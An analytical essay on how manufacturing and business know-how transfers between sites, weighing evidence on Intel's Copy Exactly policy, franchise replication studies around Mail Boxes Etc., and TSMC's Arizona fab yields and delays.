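The graphs make the evidence for the policy as a whole look stronger than it is. Intel chose which yield histories to publish and normalised the figures, so readers can see whether the yields of two lines matched but not how high either yield was. Intel also had no control group of similar factories that received the same process at the same time by the old method.

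The comparison between generations is also uneven because the two factories that did well at 0.5 micron were new, whereas the two that made the most changes at 1.0 micron were already making something else. The one new factory at 1.0 micron initially matched the development line without Copy Exactly, so some of the later success may have come from the factories being new.

Intel was also getting better at manufacturing in general. Barrett visited Japan about 20 times in the mid-1980s to learn from competitors with better factories, and concluded that they were doing nothing very sophisticated or secret. Intel then trained the whole company in statistical process control, the use of measurements to keep a process within known limits, and Barrett said the situation had improved dramatically by 1990. This general improvement cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Intel's internal post-mortem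 on the 0.8-micron yields dates from December 1991. The policy probably helped, and the typing error is good evidence of how, but the yield histories cannot show how much.

*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) describes a later episode that does not fit the success story well. Intel had trouble raising the yield of its 0.18-micron Pentium, and industry observers thought its rival AMD gained market share because it had increased production of its K7 processor more effectively. The problem may have been in the process rather than the copying, since a perfect copy of a process with a poor yield will also have a poor yield.

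### When freezing a process beats improving it

Copy Exactly required people to give up some independence. When Barrett presented the plan to 21 senior manufacturing executives, one asked whether they could vote on it. Barrett replied that they could, but he had 22 votes. Years later he said the policy still drove many employees "nuts" because they wanted to adjust their own lines.

Their objection had some basis. Companies train and reward engineers for improving things, and schools treat copying as cheating. Development engineers also lost some freedom, because they now needed production engineers' support to make a change. Intel promised production engineers that they would earn the right to lead improvements once the new line was stable and running at high volume.

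Freezing a process also means giving up better machines. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment supplier who complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". They report that nearly every chipmaker knew about the policy but that most of Intel's competitors preferred to change their processes much more aggressively while increasing production. The policy relies on a development line that closely resembles a factory. That suits a company making a few products in huge volumes better than a contract manufacturer, which makes many products and may save money by developing processes on its production machines.

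Terwiesch and Xu built a mathematical model to find out when a freeze is worthwhile. They separate two kinds of improvement that people often lump together. A pianist can practise one piece until she plays it well, or move on to a harder piece and play it badly for a while. In the same way, a factory can learn to carry out its present process better, or it can change the process. In simplified notation, the model has two moving parts:

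d*K*/d*t* = *aL* − *bC*

d*P*/d*t* = *C*

*K* is the factory's knowledge of how to carry out its current process, *L* is the effort it puts into learning, and *C* is the rate at which it changes the process. The number *a* measures how readily effort turns into knowledge, and *b* measures how much knowledge each change makes obsolete. *P* is the total amount of change so far. More knowledge raises the yield and more change lowers the cost of making a chip, so:

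cost per good chip = cost of making a chip (falls as *P* rises) ÷ yield (rises with *K*)

Suppose a chip costs $80 to make and the yield is 80 percent, so each good chip costs $100. A new machine cuts the cost of making a chip to $72, but the yield drops to 60 percent while engineers learn to use it, so each good chip costs $120. If the yield returns to 80 percent, a good chip will cost $90. The change pays off only if the yield recovers and the factory then sells enough chips to make up for the extra cost while the yield was low.

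In the model, a factory chooses its output, learning effort and rate of process change to maximise profit over a product's life. Terwiesch and Xu show that more change becomes worthwhile once the factory's knowledge rises above a threshold. Below that threshold, it may do best to make no changes at all, even if they cost nothing, because each one reduces the knowledge it already has. In one simulation, a factory that starts with little knowledge makes no process changes for the first two units of time and invests heavily in learning. This freeze lasts longer if the factory starts with less knowledge.

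A freeze is also more attractive when the process is hard to learn and small changes badly disrupt the yield. Short product lives and rapidly growing demand strengthen the case, because low yields early on then do the factory more harm. Intel's business in the 1990s fitted these conditions fairly well.

Terwiesch and Xu also consider a pilot plant, which sells nothing and only has to be good by the launch date. There, learning and changing at a steady rate works best, with no freeze at the start. Intel likewise warned against applying Copy Exactly to developing a technology, where its discipline would stifle the invention needed. Even in high-volume manufacturing, Intel wanted factories to stay matched without being identical at every moment, so that one site could try a new approach before the others adopted it.

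The model explains why a freeze can make sense, but it is weaker evidence that Intel's did. Its main result depends on the assumption that change destroys useful knowledge, whereas in an earlier model by Carrillo and Gaimon, change temporarily reduced a factory's capacity but increased its knowledge. The Intel Foundation paid for part of Terwiesch and Xu's work, and they support their theory with yield curves from Intel's 1.0- and 0.5-micron generations, so they do not provide an independent test of the policy. They also model a single plant, so they leave out one of the policy's main attractions, that several identical plants can share improvements and move products between them. Customers could also treat a second Intel factory as a backup supplier.

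### Intel's newest process

In its public remarks in 2025 and 2026 about 18A, its latest manufacturing process, Intel discussed where it makes the chips and how well they yield, but not how strictly it still applies Copy Exactly. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that Intel keeps its operations consistent by transferring expertise from its Irish fabs to those in Arizona and Oregon, which is in the spirit of the policy but much less specific than the 1998 rules.

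According to Tom's Hardware, Intel's John Pitzer said in 2025 that most or all of that year's wafers for Panther Lake, its first 18A processor, would come from Oregon, and that wafers from Arizona would follow in the first quarter of 2026. The outlet, not Intel, suggested that the company wanted the highest possible yield on its development line before it transferred the recipe, which is what one would expect under Copy Exactly.

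David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, said in 2026 that some 18A wafers were "yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026). Such variation makes a process hard to copy as well as hard to sell, because if wafers from one line differ widely, engineers will struggle to tell whether a second line differs from the first. By July, according to TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026), analysts at BlueFin Research Partners believed that Intel had resolved its yield problems and was producing steadily in both Arizona and Oregon. Intel had expected yields to reach the industry's usual level only in 2027.

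### The documents and what stood behind them

The Intel factories that received a process under Copy Exactly had excellent documents, but they also had a working production line to compare themselves with and access to the engineers who ran it. Nearly every safeguard in the method relied on that line or those engineers. The four levels of matching compared measurements from the two production lines, and the audits needed people who could walk through both. In the case of the typing error, for example, the correct recipe existed in writing, but the first sign of trouble was faulty metal lines. Engineers could narrow the problem to two possible causes because they knew that almost everything else was the same as on a production line that worked.

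Intel did not measure how much each kind of support contributed. Gray's thesis, which Dell sponsored, comes closer to measuring this, although it concerns software. Dell borrowed Intel's approach when it set out to install the same system for scheduling production and ordering parts in 12 factories around the world.

The first installation took about 4,000 person-days and the second about 1,000. Gray estimated the total for all 12 at about 24,000, compared with 36,000 if each of Dell's eight product and regional groups had developed its own system. Only the first four installations had happened, and the figures for the other eight were staffing plans. The 36,000 was his estimate of an approach Dell never tried. He observed that faults reported in the first three weeks fell with each installation, although the figure for the first was the team's estimate because nobody had logged its faults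 properly.

Uniformity had drawbacks here too. A factory that sold to large businesses could reschedule 500 computers with about ten operations, because they came in big orders, while one that sold to households might need 500 operations. The two therefore needed different things from the software. Project team members thought that, on average, the software met about 60 percent of a site's needs.

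Dell's team had written a "cookbook" of 13 chapters on how to install the system. Gray asked nine people who had passed on knowledge from earlier installations and six who had received it to rate ways of sharing what the team had learned. They gave the cookbook an average of slightly less than 3 out of 5. Fourteen of the 15 gave a 5 to moving experienced people from one installation team to the next, and the other gave it a 4. They also rated visits by experienced staff to a factory preparing for installation highly. Employees based in Austin spent 588 nights away from home between September and December 2000 supporting three of the installations. Gray concluded that written documents and remote communication were necessary but not sufficient.

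The cookbook's low score may understate its value, because people have little reason to look something up when a colleague who has already done the job is in the room. Some of Gray's respondents expected the cookbook to become more useful once the original team had left, and one said that the later installations in Malaysia and China had already used it more. Dell's and Intel's experience shows how much a good recipient can do with documents, a working original and expert help, and suggests that the last two matter a great deal. But neither company tried giving a site only the documents, so their experience doesn't show how far a good recipient would have got with those alone.

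## A franchise that changed the recipe, then followed it

Intel could order its factories to stop making local changes. Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of shops that sell shipping, printing and other services to small businesses, had less control over the people who took its business abroad. Three founders started the chain in San Diego in 1980 and sold the first franchise that year, according to Franchising.eu's *The MBE Empire*. To enter a new country, the company sold one investor, the *master licensee*, the right to build a network of franchised shops there, along with a 52-week plan of 335 steps for building it.

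BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, a report on research by Robert Jensen of Brigham Young University, says that franchise companies watch individual shop owners closely but usually give master licensees much more leeway. So a master licensee who had paid for the know-how and had it in writing could still choose how much of it to use.

### Two approaches in one country

*Adaptation of Know-how for Cross-border Transfer* (Szulanski, Jensen and Lee, 2003) follows a franchise's move into Israel over five years. The Israeli licensee wanted the business to succeed and had the manuals, but changed the model before running it as designed, and the network stopped growing. The licensee then returned to the original practices, and the network grew quickly. *Presumptive adaptation and the effectiveness of knowledge transfer* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2006) calls this later growth "remarkably rapid" and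 attributes the stall to the early changes.

The researchers treat the case as a quasi-experiment, which resembles an experiment except that researchers do not decide who gets which treatment. Because the licensee tried both approaches in Israel, the country's language, laws and size cannot explain why one worked better than the other. But the licensee tried them one after the other, and other things may have changed in between.

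The first shops in a country are probably the hardest to open, because nobody there has heard of the brand, so growth might have picked up anyway. The licensee had also learned about the market during the stalled period and may have carried out the plan better as a result. Both effects should build gradually, so they explain a slow improvement better than a sudden one. New managers or renewed effort are harder to rule out, because a business that changes its strategy after a failure often changes its people and priorities too. A licensee is also most likely to change course after an unusually bad spell, when some recovery is likely whatever it does.

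Rapid growth may not have lasted, either. In an undated interview with the trade magazine Global Franchise, Mail Boxes Etc. listed Israel among the countries where it was looking for a master licensee.

A comparison across countries helps with some of these doubts. *Growing through copying* (Szulanski and Jensen, 2008) used panel data (repeated observations of the same units over time) on 23 countries to relate how closely master licensees copied the plan to how fast their networks grew. BYU News reports that, after eight years, a licensee who followed 33 more of the plan's 335 steps had 20 more shops, and one who followed the whole plan had 163 more than the average licensee, who followed about half of it.

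These two figures are not proportional. At 20 shops for every 33 steps, the missing half of the plan would add only about 100 shops. So each extra step must have helped licensees more when they already followed most of the others. That could be because the steps depend on one another, or because each new shop makes the next one easier to open.

The comparison across 23 countries does not establish cause and effect, because a licensee with plenty of money and an easy market would find it easier both to complete the steps and to open shops. Jensen's two examples have a similar weakness. The Austrian licensee changed the plan and grew slowly, while the Canadian one copied it exactly and built what became the company's second-largest network. But Canada is also much larger than Austria and more like the United States. The Israeli case avoids this problem because the country stayed the same, so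 the two kinds of evidence are stronger together.

Israel nonetheless fits poorly with the claim that written know-how is hard to use. The licensee's trouble came from departing from the documents, and following them worked well. Licensees could presumably also ask the company for help, so the case doesn't show how useful the plan would have been by itself. It does suggest that recipients sometimes struggle because they don't trust good instructions, rather than because the instructions leave too much out.

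### Why early changes are hard to repair

The Austrian licensee thought his market differed too much from America's for the plan to work unaltered, so he recruited more educated and sophisticated franchisees who could innovate in their own shops. They expected a higher return on their money. When his changes did not produce it, fewer people wanted to buy a franchise, and the network grew more slowly. The choice of whom to recruit turned out to affect how much a shop needed to earn, though the two decisions had looked separate.

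Jensen said there was a reason for each of the 335 steps, but that "nobody knows for sure which of those 335 steps are important and which aren't". The source therefore faces causal ambiguity as well as the recipient. Suppose that 30 of the steps are essential and that a licensee, with no idea which, drops ten at random. The chance that all ten are nonessential is 305/335 × 304/334 × … × 296/326, or about 39 percent. The licensee therefore has about a 61 percent chance of dropping at least one essential step, and would be almost certain to do so by dropping half the plan.

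A licensee who knows the country should choose better than chance. Those who favour copying and those who favour adapting disagree mainly about how much better. An investor may know a great deal about Austrian customers but very little about why an American franchise plan works.

The second kind of damage is that the licensee learns less from failure. If a licensee runs the original and it fails, the cause is probably something about the country, and the licensee can start looking for it. If a licensee changes the original first and then fails, the cause could be the country, the changes, or a combination. Szulanski and Jensen define *presumptive adaptation* as adaptation that removes the diagnostic value of the original practice. The licensee presumes that it can fine-tune a modified practice without consulting a working example.

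A working example of this kind is called a *template*. A licensee can learn from a written plan that new franchisees need two weeks of training, but one who visits a successful network can also see what a well-trained franchisee does and ask questions the plan's writers never thought of. If the copy later performs badly, the licensee can look for differences from the template, as Intel's engineers did when they compared a new production line with the original. A template is much less useful if the copy differs too much from it. Comparing a shop's sales with those of a shop in San Diego reveals little if the two have different products, customers and kinds of owner.

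In *Getting It Right the Second Time*, Szulanski and Winter (2002) used this reasoning to advise managers to copy existing practices exactly and modify them only once the copy is working. The article's summary also claims that nearly all attempts at replication fail, which Szulanski's 1996 survey could not show.

The value of templates is easier to test when a company has used them only some of the time. Jensen and Szulanski (2007), in *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer*, followed Rank Xerox for eight years as it made three successive efforts to transfer practices to its units in 15 western European countries. They call this a naturally occurring "repeated-treatment" quasi-experiment, meaning that the treatment starts and stops more than once. A rival explanation, such as growing experience, would have to follow the same pattern to account for the results. Szulanski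 told INSEAD Knowledge, his business school's magazine, that good results are "a lot more difficult" to get without a template, and put the gain in effectiveness at perhaps 30 to 50 percent.

### Two larger studies

Researchers had generally expected that adapting a practice to its new surroundings would make it easier to transfer, especially between countries with very different institutions. Jensen and Szulanski's 2004 finding that adaptation made transfers stickier was therefore a surprise. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates relationships between things that researchers can measure only indirectly, through several questions each. They counted only changes made before or during the transfer.

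The four practices given as examples in *Stickiness and the adaptation of organizational practices in cross-border knowledge transfers* match those in the 1996 survey, so the paper almost certainly reused that survey's sample. The survey questions printed in the paper also weaken its result. One of the seven items on adaptation asked whether the recipient had made "unnecessary modifications", and another asked whether it had modified the practice against experts' advice. Anyone who agreed with either was already judging the changes to be bad. A third item asked whether an unexpectedly different environment had forced unforeseen changes. Szulanski had counted that same problem as a sign of difficulty in 1996, so part of his earlier measure of stickiness was now treated as a cause of it.

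Difficulty could also lead to adaptation. If a practice suits the recipient badly, the recipient will struggle with it and have to change it a lot. One of the study's items was whether the practice "had to be adapted to make it workable", which describes that situation. The study is decent evidence that adaptation and difficulty go together, but only weak evidence that leaving the practice alone would have made those transfers easier.

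Evidence on survival is stronger because it does not rely on anyone's opinion of how a transfer went. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Winter, Szulanski, Ringov and colleagues, 2012) examined whether units of a large franchise were more likely to fail if they departed from the company's template. *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the figures from a 2007 conference version of the paper. The researchers had revenue data, broken down by type of product or service, for nearly 2,500 American outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 111 closed during the period, after an average of 3.4 years.

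Headquarters recommended 12 standard products and the share of revenue each should bring in, from 36 percent for the first to 2 percent for the last. The researchers measured how far each outlet's actual mix was from the recommended one. They controlled for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of ownership and nearby competitors. An outlet one standard deviation further from the recommended mix was twice as likely to fail.

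Outlets with unusual mixes also tended to sell products that were not on the list, which suggests that their owners had chosen to depart from it rather than just responding to what local customers wanted. An outlet whose share of revenue from unlisted products was one standard deviation higher was also twice as likely to fail, whatever its mix of standard products.

About 4.4 percent of the outlets closed during the study, so doubling a typical outlet's risk would raise it to only about 9 percent. Some owners may also have added new products because their shops were already failing. Controlling for past growth reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it, since an owner may see trouble coming before it appears in the sales figures. The researchers had no data on costs, so they could not tell whether the most faithful outlets were also the most profitable.

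Departing from the standard might also hurt a franchise outlet for reasons other than causal ambiguity. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines* (2022) points out that customers may punish a shop that does not seem to belong to its chain. Such a shop also fits badly with the chain's shared logistics, support and control systems, so it gets less help. These penalties come from being part of a chain, so an independent business that borrowed the same ideas would not face them. The franchise results therefore probably overstate how much a copier loses by changing a method.

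The same work, which covers eleven years of a large American chain's openings, found that outlets followed the standard less closely where the chain was expanding faster. It attributes this to the limited attention of regional staff, who have to open new outlets and also check on the old ones. Outlets with more operating experience were less affected. Departures from a template therefore come partly from neglect, and not always from an owner's belief that the local market is special.

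Much of this evidence may come from a single company. The chain in the survival study sold business services, office supplies and photocopying, mainly to small and home offices, which sounds like Mail Boxes Etc. The same few researchers also did most of the studies.

### When adaptation is necessary

The older view is that a company should adapt a practice to its new surroundings as quickly as possible. Its supporters cite local institutions, people's motivation and efficiency. Many managers add that the people who work in a market know it best. For example, companies that sell shampoo in India benefit from offering smaller packs at lower prices.

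Mail Boxes Etc. itself seems to favor some adaptation. Its *Why become a Master Licensee* tells prospective licensees that they will adapt the concept to local conditions. In *MBE signed Master Franchise Agreements for 13 new countries in 2017*, the company's head of worldwide development credited its international success to its "ability to adapt the business model". Both are marketing material aimed at entrepreneurs, who may not want to follow 335 steps in order. Still, a company that believed strictly in exact copying probably wouldn't advertise adaptation.

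Israel also provides a counter-example. Global Franchise's *How not to fail in Israel* attributes Starbucks' failure there partly to a misunderstanding of how Israelis drink coffee. They tend to linger over it, and the successful local chains serve fresh food made to order, whereas Starbucks offered food to grab and go. The article also raises the possibility that Starbucks chose the wrong partner, a company that mostly ran petrol stations. An explanation made after the event proves little, but this one illustrates a risk of copying first. A business that sells something customers don't want may run out of money before it learns what to change.

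Some researchers doubt that copying and adapting are simple alternatives. D'Adderio (2014), in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, argues that how precisely people copy a template depends on the groups involved and the objects they use, so an order to copy exactly won't produce the same result everywhere. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* finds that a unit may depart from the standard as a side effect of trying to pass on what it has learned. A chain that prevented every departure might therefore lose a source of improvements.

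The evidence for copying applies best when the recipient is new to a practice with a good record, cannot explain why it works, and still has a working original for comparison. Adaptation is safer when the recipient can name a specific mismatch and predict what the change will affect. Intel's engineers knew that Europe's mains voltage was different and which machines it would affect, whereas the Austrian licensee had only a general feeling that his country was different.

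Experience can teach a recipient enough about a model to adapt it. The Canadian licensee also doubted that the American model suited his country, but he copied it for four years and changed it only when he felt he understood why it succeeded. Across the 23 countries, Jensen found that the advantage of copying faded after about eight years, and that catering to the local market then mattered more.

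## TSMC's first Arizona plant

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest contract chipmaker, making chips that other companies, such as Nvidia and Apple, have designed. It has historically kept its most advanced plants in Taiwan. With its first plant in Phoenix, Arizona, it moved one of the most difficult manufacturing processes in the world to a new country. TSMC owned the Arizona plant and sent its own engineers to help, whereas the foreign licensees of Mail Boxes Etc. could decide for themselves how much of the American plan to follow.

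### From announcement to profit

TSMC announced the plant in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion, and began construction in April 2021, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*. The building was complete by mid-2022, slightly behind schedule, and TSMC began moving in its machines that December. This stage normally takes about a year, according to Shilov's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers* (2023).

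In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that production would be delayed until 2025 because too few workers knew how to install equipment in a chip plant. The length of the delay depends on the original date, which Shilov gives as early 2024 and Gordon (2023), in *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers*, gives as late 2024.

In April 2024, the plant ran its first engineering wafers, which are trial wafers for checking the process. Volume production started in the fourth quarter of that year, according to UA.News' *TSMC receives a record $5.1 billion in subsidies* (2026), which relays a Taipei Times report. The plant therefore slightly beat its revised date. It was most of a year late if the original target was early 2024, but hardly late if the target was late 2024. Companies also have some latitude in deciding when "volume production" has begun.

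In 2025, its first full year of volume production, the Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (New Taiwan dollars), or about $514 million, according to ANI's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges* (2026). Only about a third of that, NT$5.36 billion, was operating income, the profit from its actual business, according to TSMC's accounts. The rest came from other sources, perhaps interest or tax items.

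Profit then rose to NT$53.99 billion in the first nine months of 2026, from NT$4.77 billion in the same months of 2025, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電美國廠獲利爆發 前三季大賺539億、年增逾10倍*, a Taiwanese news report from November 2026. It also reports that TSMC's subsidiaries in the United States, Germany, Japan and China together received about NT$167 billion in government grants in the third quarter, after almost nothing in the first half of the year. Arizona's profit barely changed between the second quarter (NT$17.3 billion) and the third (NT$17.9 billion), so the grants did not simply become profit. But they help pay for buildings and machines, so they probably lower the plant's costs for years.

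The second Arizona fab will use a 3-nanometre process, a generation ahead of the 4-nanometre process in the first. (The numbers are now names for generations and don't measure any part of the chip.) TSMC first aimed to start the fab in 2026, then postponed it to 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 C.C. Wei, the chief executive, moved the date up to the second half of 2027 under pressure from American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October the building was finished and TSMC was installing machines, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, Wei said on the results call transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). TSMC was also building a third fab and planned to break ground on a fifth phase of the site on 4 December 2026, according to Boak's *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion*.

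### Sorting the difficulties

The plant has had many kinds of problems, most of which would have affected any large factory in the Arizona desert. Only problems with the chip process itself are direct evidence that process knowledge is hard to transfer.

The delay Liu announced in 2023 came from installing the machines. Each machine in a fab needs connections to very pure gases, water, vacuum and exhaust lines, in a room that has to stay almost free of dust. Local workers did not know TSMC's requirements, so the company sent people who did. Shilov cites a Nikkei report of a 500-person team from Taiwan whose experience ranged from building a fab's electrical systems to getting its machines to work together.

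A lack of know-how contributed to the delay, but it was know-how about fitting out a factory. Poor yields cannot have been the cause, because the plant ran no wafers until nine months after Liu's statement. The boundary between this know-how and know-how about making chips is not sharp, since an installer could easily get a detail like Intel's cooling hose wrong. But if TSMC's installers had made many such mistakes, yields should have suffered later.

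Gordon suggests that a weak chip market may have been another reason for the delay. TSMC expected its 2023 sales to fall by 10 percent, and a company with idle machines at home loses little by opening a new plant late. But Shilov reports that TSMC expected to be running at full capacity in 2024, which would have made a late opening more costly. The weak market may have made the delay easier to accept without causing it.

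The second fab will provide a rough check on how much of the problem came from being new to the site. The first fab took about two years to go from receiving its first machines to volume production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines were due to start arriving at the second in the fourth quarter of 2026, a year or less before the planned start of production. If TSMC keeps to that schedule with a more advanced process, the slow installation at the first plant will look like a result of building in Arizona for the first time.

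The evidence about permits is thinner. Yeh Chun-hsien, who heads Taiwan's National Development Council, said in May 2026 that TSMC had named its four main obstacles in Arizona as utilities (especially water), complex regulation, slow visas and a labour shortage. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports his remarks third-hand and gives no estimate of the delay or expense each obstacle caused. Water and regulation have nothing to do with whether a recipe works. Visas are a partial exception, because keeping experts out of the country also keeps out the know-how they carry in their heads.

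TSMC was in conflict with both the construction unions and the engineers it hired to run the plant. Its founder, Morris Chang, called President Biden's promise to build the plant with union labour "painful", and the company reached an agreement with the unions only in late 2023. Gordon quotes employees who complained on Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers, about twelve-hour days and a company that "is about obedience". American trainees in Taiwan also clashed with veteran staff over the top-down management.

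Anonymous reviews are poor evidence of how common a complaint is, since unhappy employees have more reason to write them. The clashes in Taiwan matter more here because they were between the people teaching the process and the people learning it. They resemble what Szulanski called an arduous relationship, one of his three largest barriers to transfer. If they slowed the learning, though, the effect is hard to see in the reported yields. They may instead have lost TSMC money and recruits, particularly as Intel also has plants in Arizona and, Gordon notes, pays well for scarce talent.

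Chips from Arizona cost more to make. TSMC forecast in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that new overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. In October it estimated the 2026 reduction at nearly 2 points and still expected 3 to 4 points in the next few years.

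A small drop in the company's overall margin can reflect a much larger gap at the plants causing it. If overseas plants brought in a tenth of revenue and lowered the overall margin by 2 points, their own margin would be 20 points below that of the plants at home. However, the forecast covers all the new overseas fabs and does not separate the causes. Wages and construction costs could produce such a gap even if every wafer were flawless. Smaller scale could also contribute. Shilov expected the first Arizona fab to process about 20,000 wafers a month, a fifth of what one of TSMC's largest plants handles.

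TSMC also expected its new 2-nanometre process, which is starting production in Taiwan, to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. That is more than the reduction it attributed to its overseas fabs for the year.

Two other figures that make the project look like a failure have ordinary explanations. The Arizona subsidiary had operating losses of about $1.25 billion over its first four years, according to TrendForce, but for nearly all of that time it had no chips to sell. The planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, mainly because TSMC now plans 12 facilities on the site.

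The subsidiary's profit fell by 99 percent in the third quarter of 2025, from NT$4.23 billion to NT$41 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Chen's *TSMC reportedly set to build 12 Arizona fabs* gives two accounts of the cause, both from unnamed sources. In one, a power failure at a gas supplier stopped the plant for several hours and ruined thousands of wafers. In the other, the purity of the gas from the supplier, Linde, became unstable, and TSMC halted production to protect its yields. TSMC declined to comment. The article's details need some caution, because it also says that the second fab will use a 2-nanometre process, which contradicts TSMC's own plans.

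Either way, the fault started outside the plant. It shows that a process depends on its surroundings, since a fab in Taiwan has different suppliers and different arrangements for when one fails. But the plant was already producing in volume, and the problem passed quickly. The annual and nine-month figures together imply a profit of about NT$11.4 billion in the following quarter.

That leaves the chip process. If TSMC's process knowledge had been hard to transfer, we would expect yields in Arizona to have dipped, as in the "Intel U". These reports cover problems from water to unions, but none describes a period when the machines ran properly and the chips were bad.

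### How good the yields are

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's American division, told a webinar that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. Someone who took part passed the figure on to Bloomberg (Hawkins, 2024, *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push*). TSMC would not comment on it directly, but pointed to Wei's statement a week earlier that the trial wafers had "a very good yield".

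In July 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in an interview published by The Korea Times that the first Arizona fab was achieving yields "as good as" those of the flagship fab in Taiwan. Arizona may still have had the lead Cassidy described, since Cassidy compared it with similar plants and Huang compared it with the flagship.

Neither man gave the yield itself, and the 4-point lead is hard to interpret without it. A simple model of yield assumes that defects land on a wafer at random, so that:

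yield = *e*^(−*AD*)

*A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the average number of defects per unit area. If the Taiwanese plants had a yield of 90 percent, a yield of 94 percent on the same chip would mean about 41 percent fewer defects, which would be remarkable for a new copy of a working plant. If their yield were 60 percent, then 64 percent would mean about 13 percent fewer defects, which is much more plausible.

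The comparison may also be between plants that make chips of different sizes. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is about 90 percent for a chip of one square centimetre and about 82 percent for a chip of two. Two equally good plants could therefore differ by 8 or 9 points because one makes larger chips. Cassidy may have allowed for this by saying "comparable", but the remark was reported by a listener, without details.

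Cassidy's claim also dates from before the plant started volume production. It was making few wafers on new machines, with many experts on hand, and a plant in that position may do better than it will once it is busy. Huang's claim is less impressive but more useful, because it covers a plant that had been in volume production for well over a year.

Both men had reasons to speak well of the plant. TSMC was still waiting for the American government to finalise $6.6 billion in grants when Cassidy spoke, and Huang was defending a decision to invest another $100 billion. No independent body has confirmed either claim, but TSMC could not hide bad yields for long from the customers whose chips it makes in Phoenix, and those customers asked it to speed up the second fab. TSMC's willingness to invest is weaker evidence of good yields than it looks, because the company also had political reasons to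 expand in the United States.

There is enough evidence to conclude that the process works about as well in Arizona as in Taiwan, but not that it works better.

### What TSMC sent with the process

The 4-nanometre process that TSMC brought to Phoenix is a refinement of a 5-nanometre process it had been running in volume in Taiwan since 2020, so the company had had years to find the process's faults. Arizona's engineers had a working original to copy and compare their work with, much as engineers did at factories under Intel's Copy Exactly policy.

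Many of those engineers had also seen the original in person, because TSMC required new engineers to train in Taiwan for as long as 18 months. This training was something like the apprenticeship that Polanyi had in mind.

TSMC also sent experienced staff to Arizona, including more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers on three-year postings, according to a CommonWealth Magazine report cited by TrendForce. If all of these engineers stay for the full term, they will contribute more than 3,000 person-years of work. Not all of that work goes into the transfer, because they also do ordinary jobs that the plant would otherwise have had to hire for, but it is still a very large amount of help.

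By May 2026 many of these postings were nearing their end, and TSMC was expected to try to extend some of them. If yields hold up once most of the visitors have gone home, the American staff have learned the process. A fall in yields would mean the staff had not learned everything the visiting experts knew.

### Why new processes start in Taiwan

TSMC is cautious mainly because starting up the most advanced processes requires "very close collaboration between the R&D and operation functions", Huang said in his July 2026 interview. He said this work "has to be in Taiwan". The company can consider moving a process abroad once it is stable.

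When a new process produces a bad wafer, the cause may be a machine that someone has set up wrongly or a flaw in the design of the process. The engineer who runs the machine can find a setup error, but often only the people who developed the process can find a design flaw. If they work nearby, they can look at the wafer, suggest a change and see the result within days. Each change then alters the recipe that everyone else uses.

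If TSMC started the process in Taiwan and Phoenix at the same time, the Phoenix engineers would be copying something that kept changing. They would also have no reliable original to compare their line with, so a low yield could come from errors in copying or from the process itself. Running the process in Taiwan for a long time first also lets the developers learn which details matter and write them down, so the documents sent abroad should be better.

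This also fits Terwiesch and Xu's argument that a factory should freeze its process if its staff know little about it. Staff at a new overseas plant are in that position, but a new process needs constant change. TSMC avoids this conflict by making most of the changes before it transfers the process abroad.

The schedule fits Huang's account. TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025. Its second Arizona fab is due to start nearly two years later, with the older 3-nanometre process. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, TSMC has also applied for tax breaks for a possible plant in Texas, which would start making 2-nanometre or more advanced chips in 2031, six years after Taiwan began 2-nanometre production.

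The lag may also have other causes. Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs may be, so the company has a political reason to keep its newest processes at home even if it could move them sooner. Huang also said that land in Taiwan is scarce, so TSMC uses it for its most advanced processes. That would explain why older processes go abroad even if know-how were easy to transfer.

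The lag is not fixed either. In October 2025, according to TrendForce, Wei said that TSMC was preparing to bring 2-nanometre and more advanced technology to Arizona faster because of demand from AI customers. TSMC also plans a research and development centre at the site. If developers and production engineers eventually work together in Phoenix, Huang's reason for starting in Taiwan will be weaker.

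TSMC is less flexible about who runs a plant. It has been talking with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, about using some of the capacity there. Wei said in October 2026 that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate the factory. TSMC may insist on control to protect its secrets or quality as much as because teaching another company is difficult. Either way, control keeps the transfer inside TSMC, which can choose the staff and send help.

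TSMC moves only stable processes, so its record abroad covers the easier transfers. Good yields in Arizona don't show how well a second site would do with a process still in development.

### Washington state and Kumamoto

TSMC was making chips in the United States before it built its Arizona plant. Its plant in Washington state started in the 1990s as WaferTech, and the subsidiary that runs it, now called TSMC Washington, dates from 1996. The plant still makes chips on 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size than the 12-inch wafers used in Arizona.

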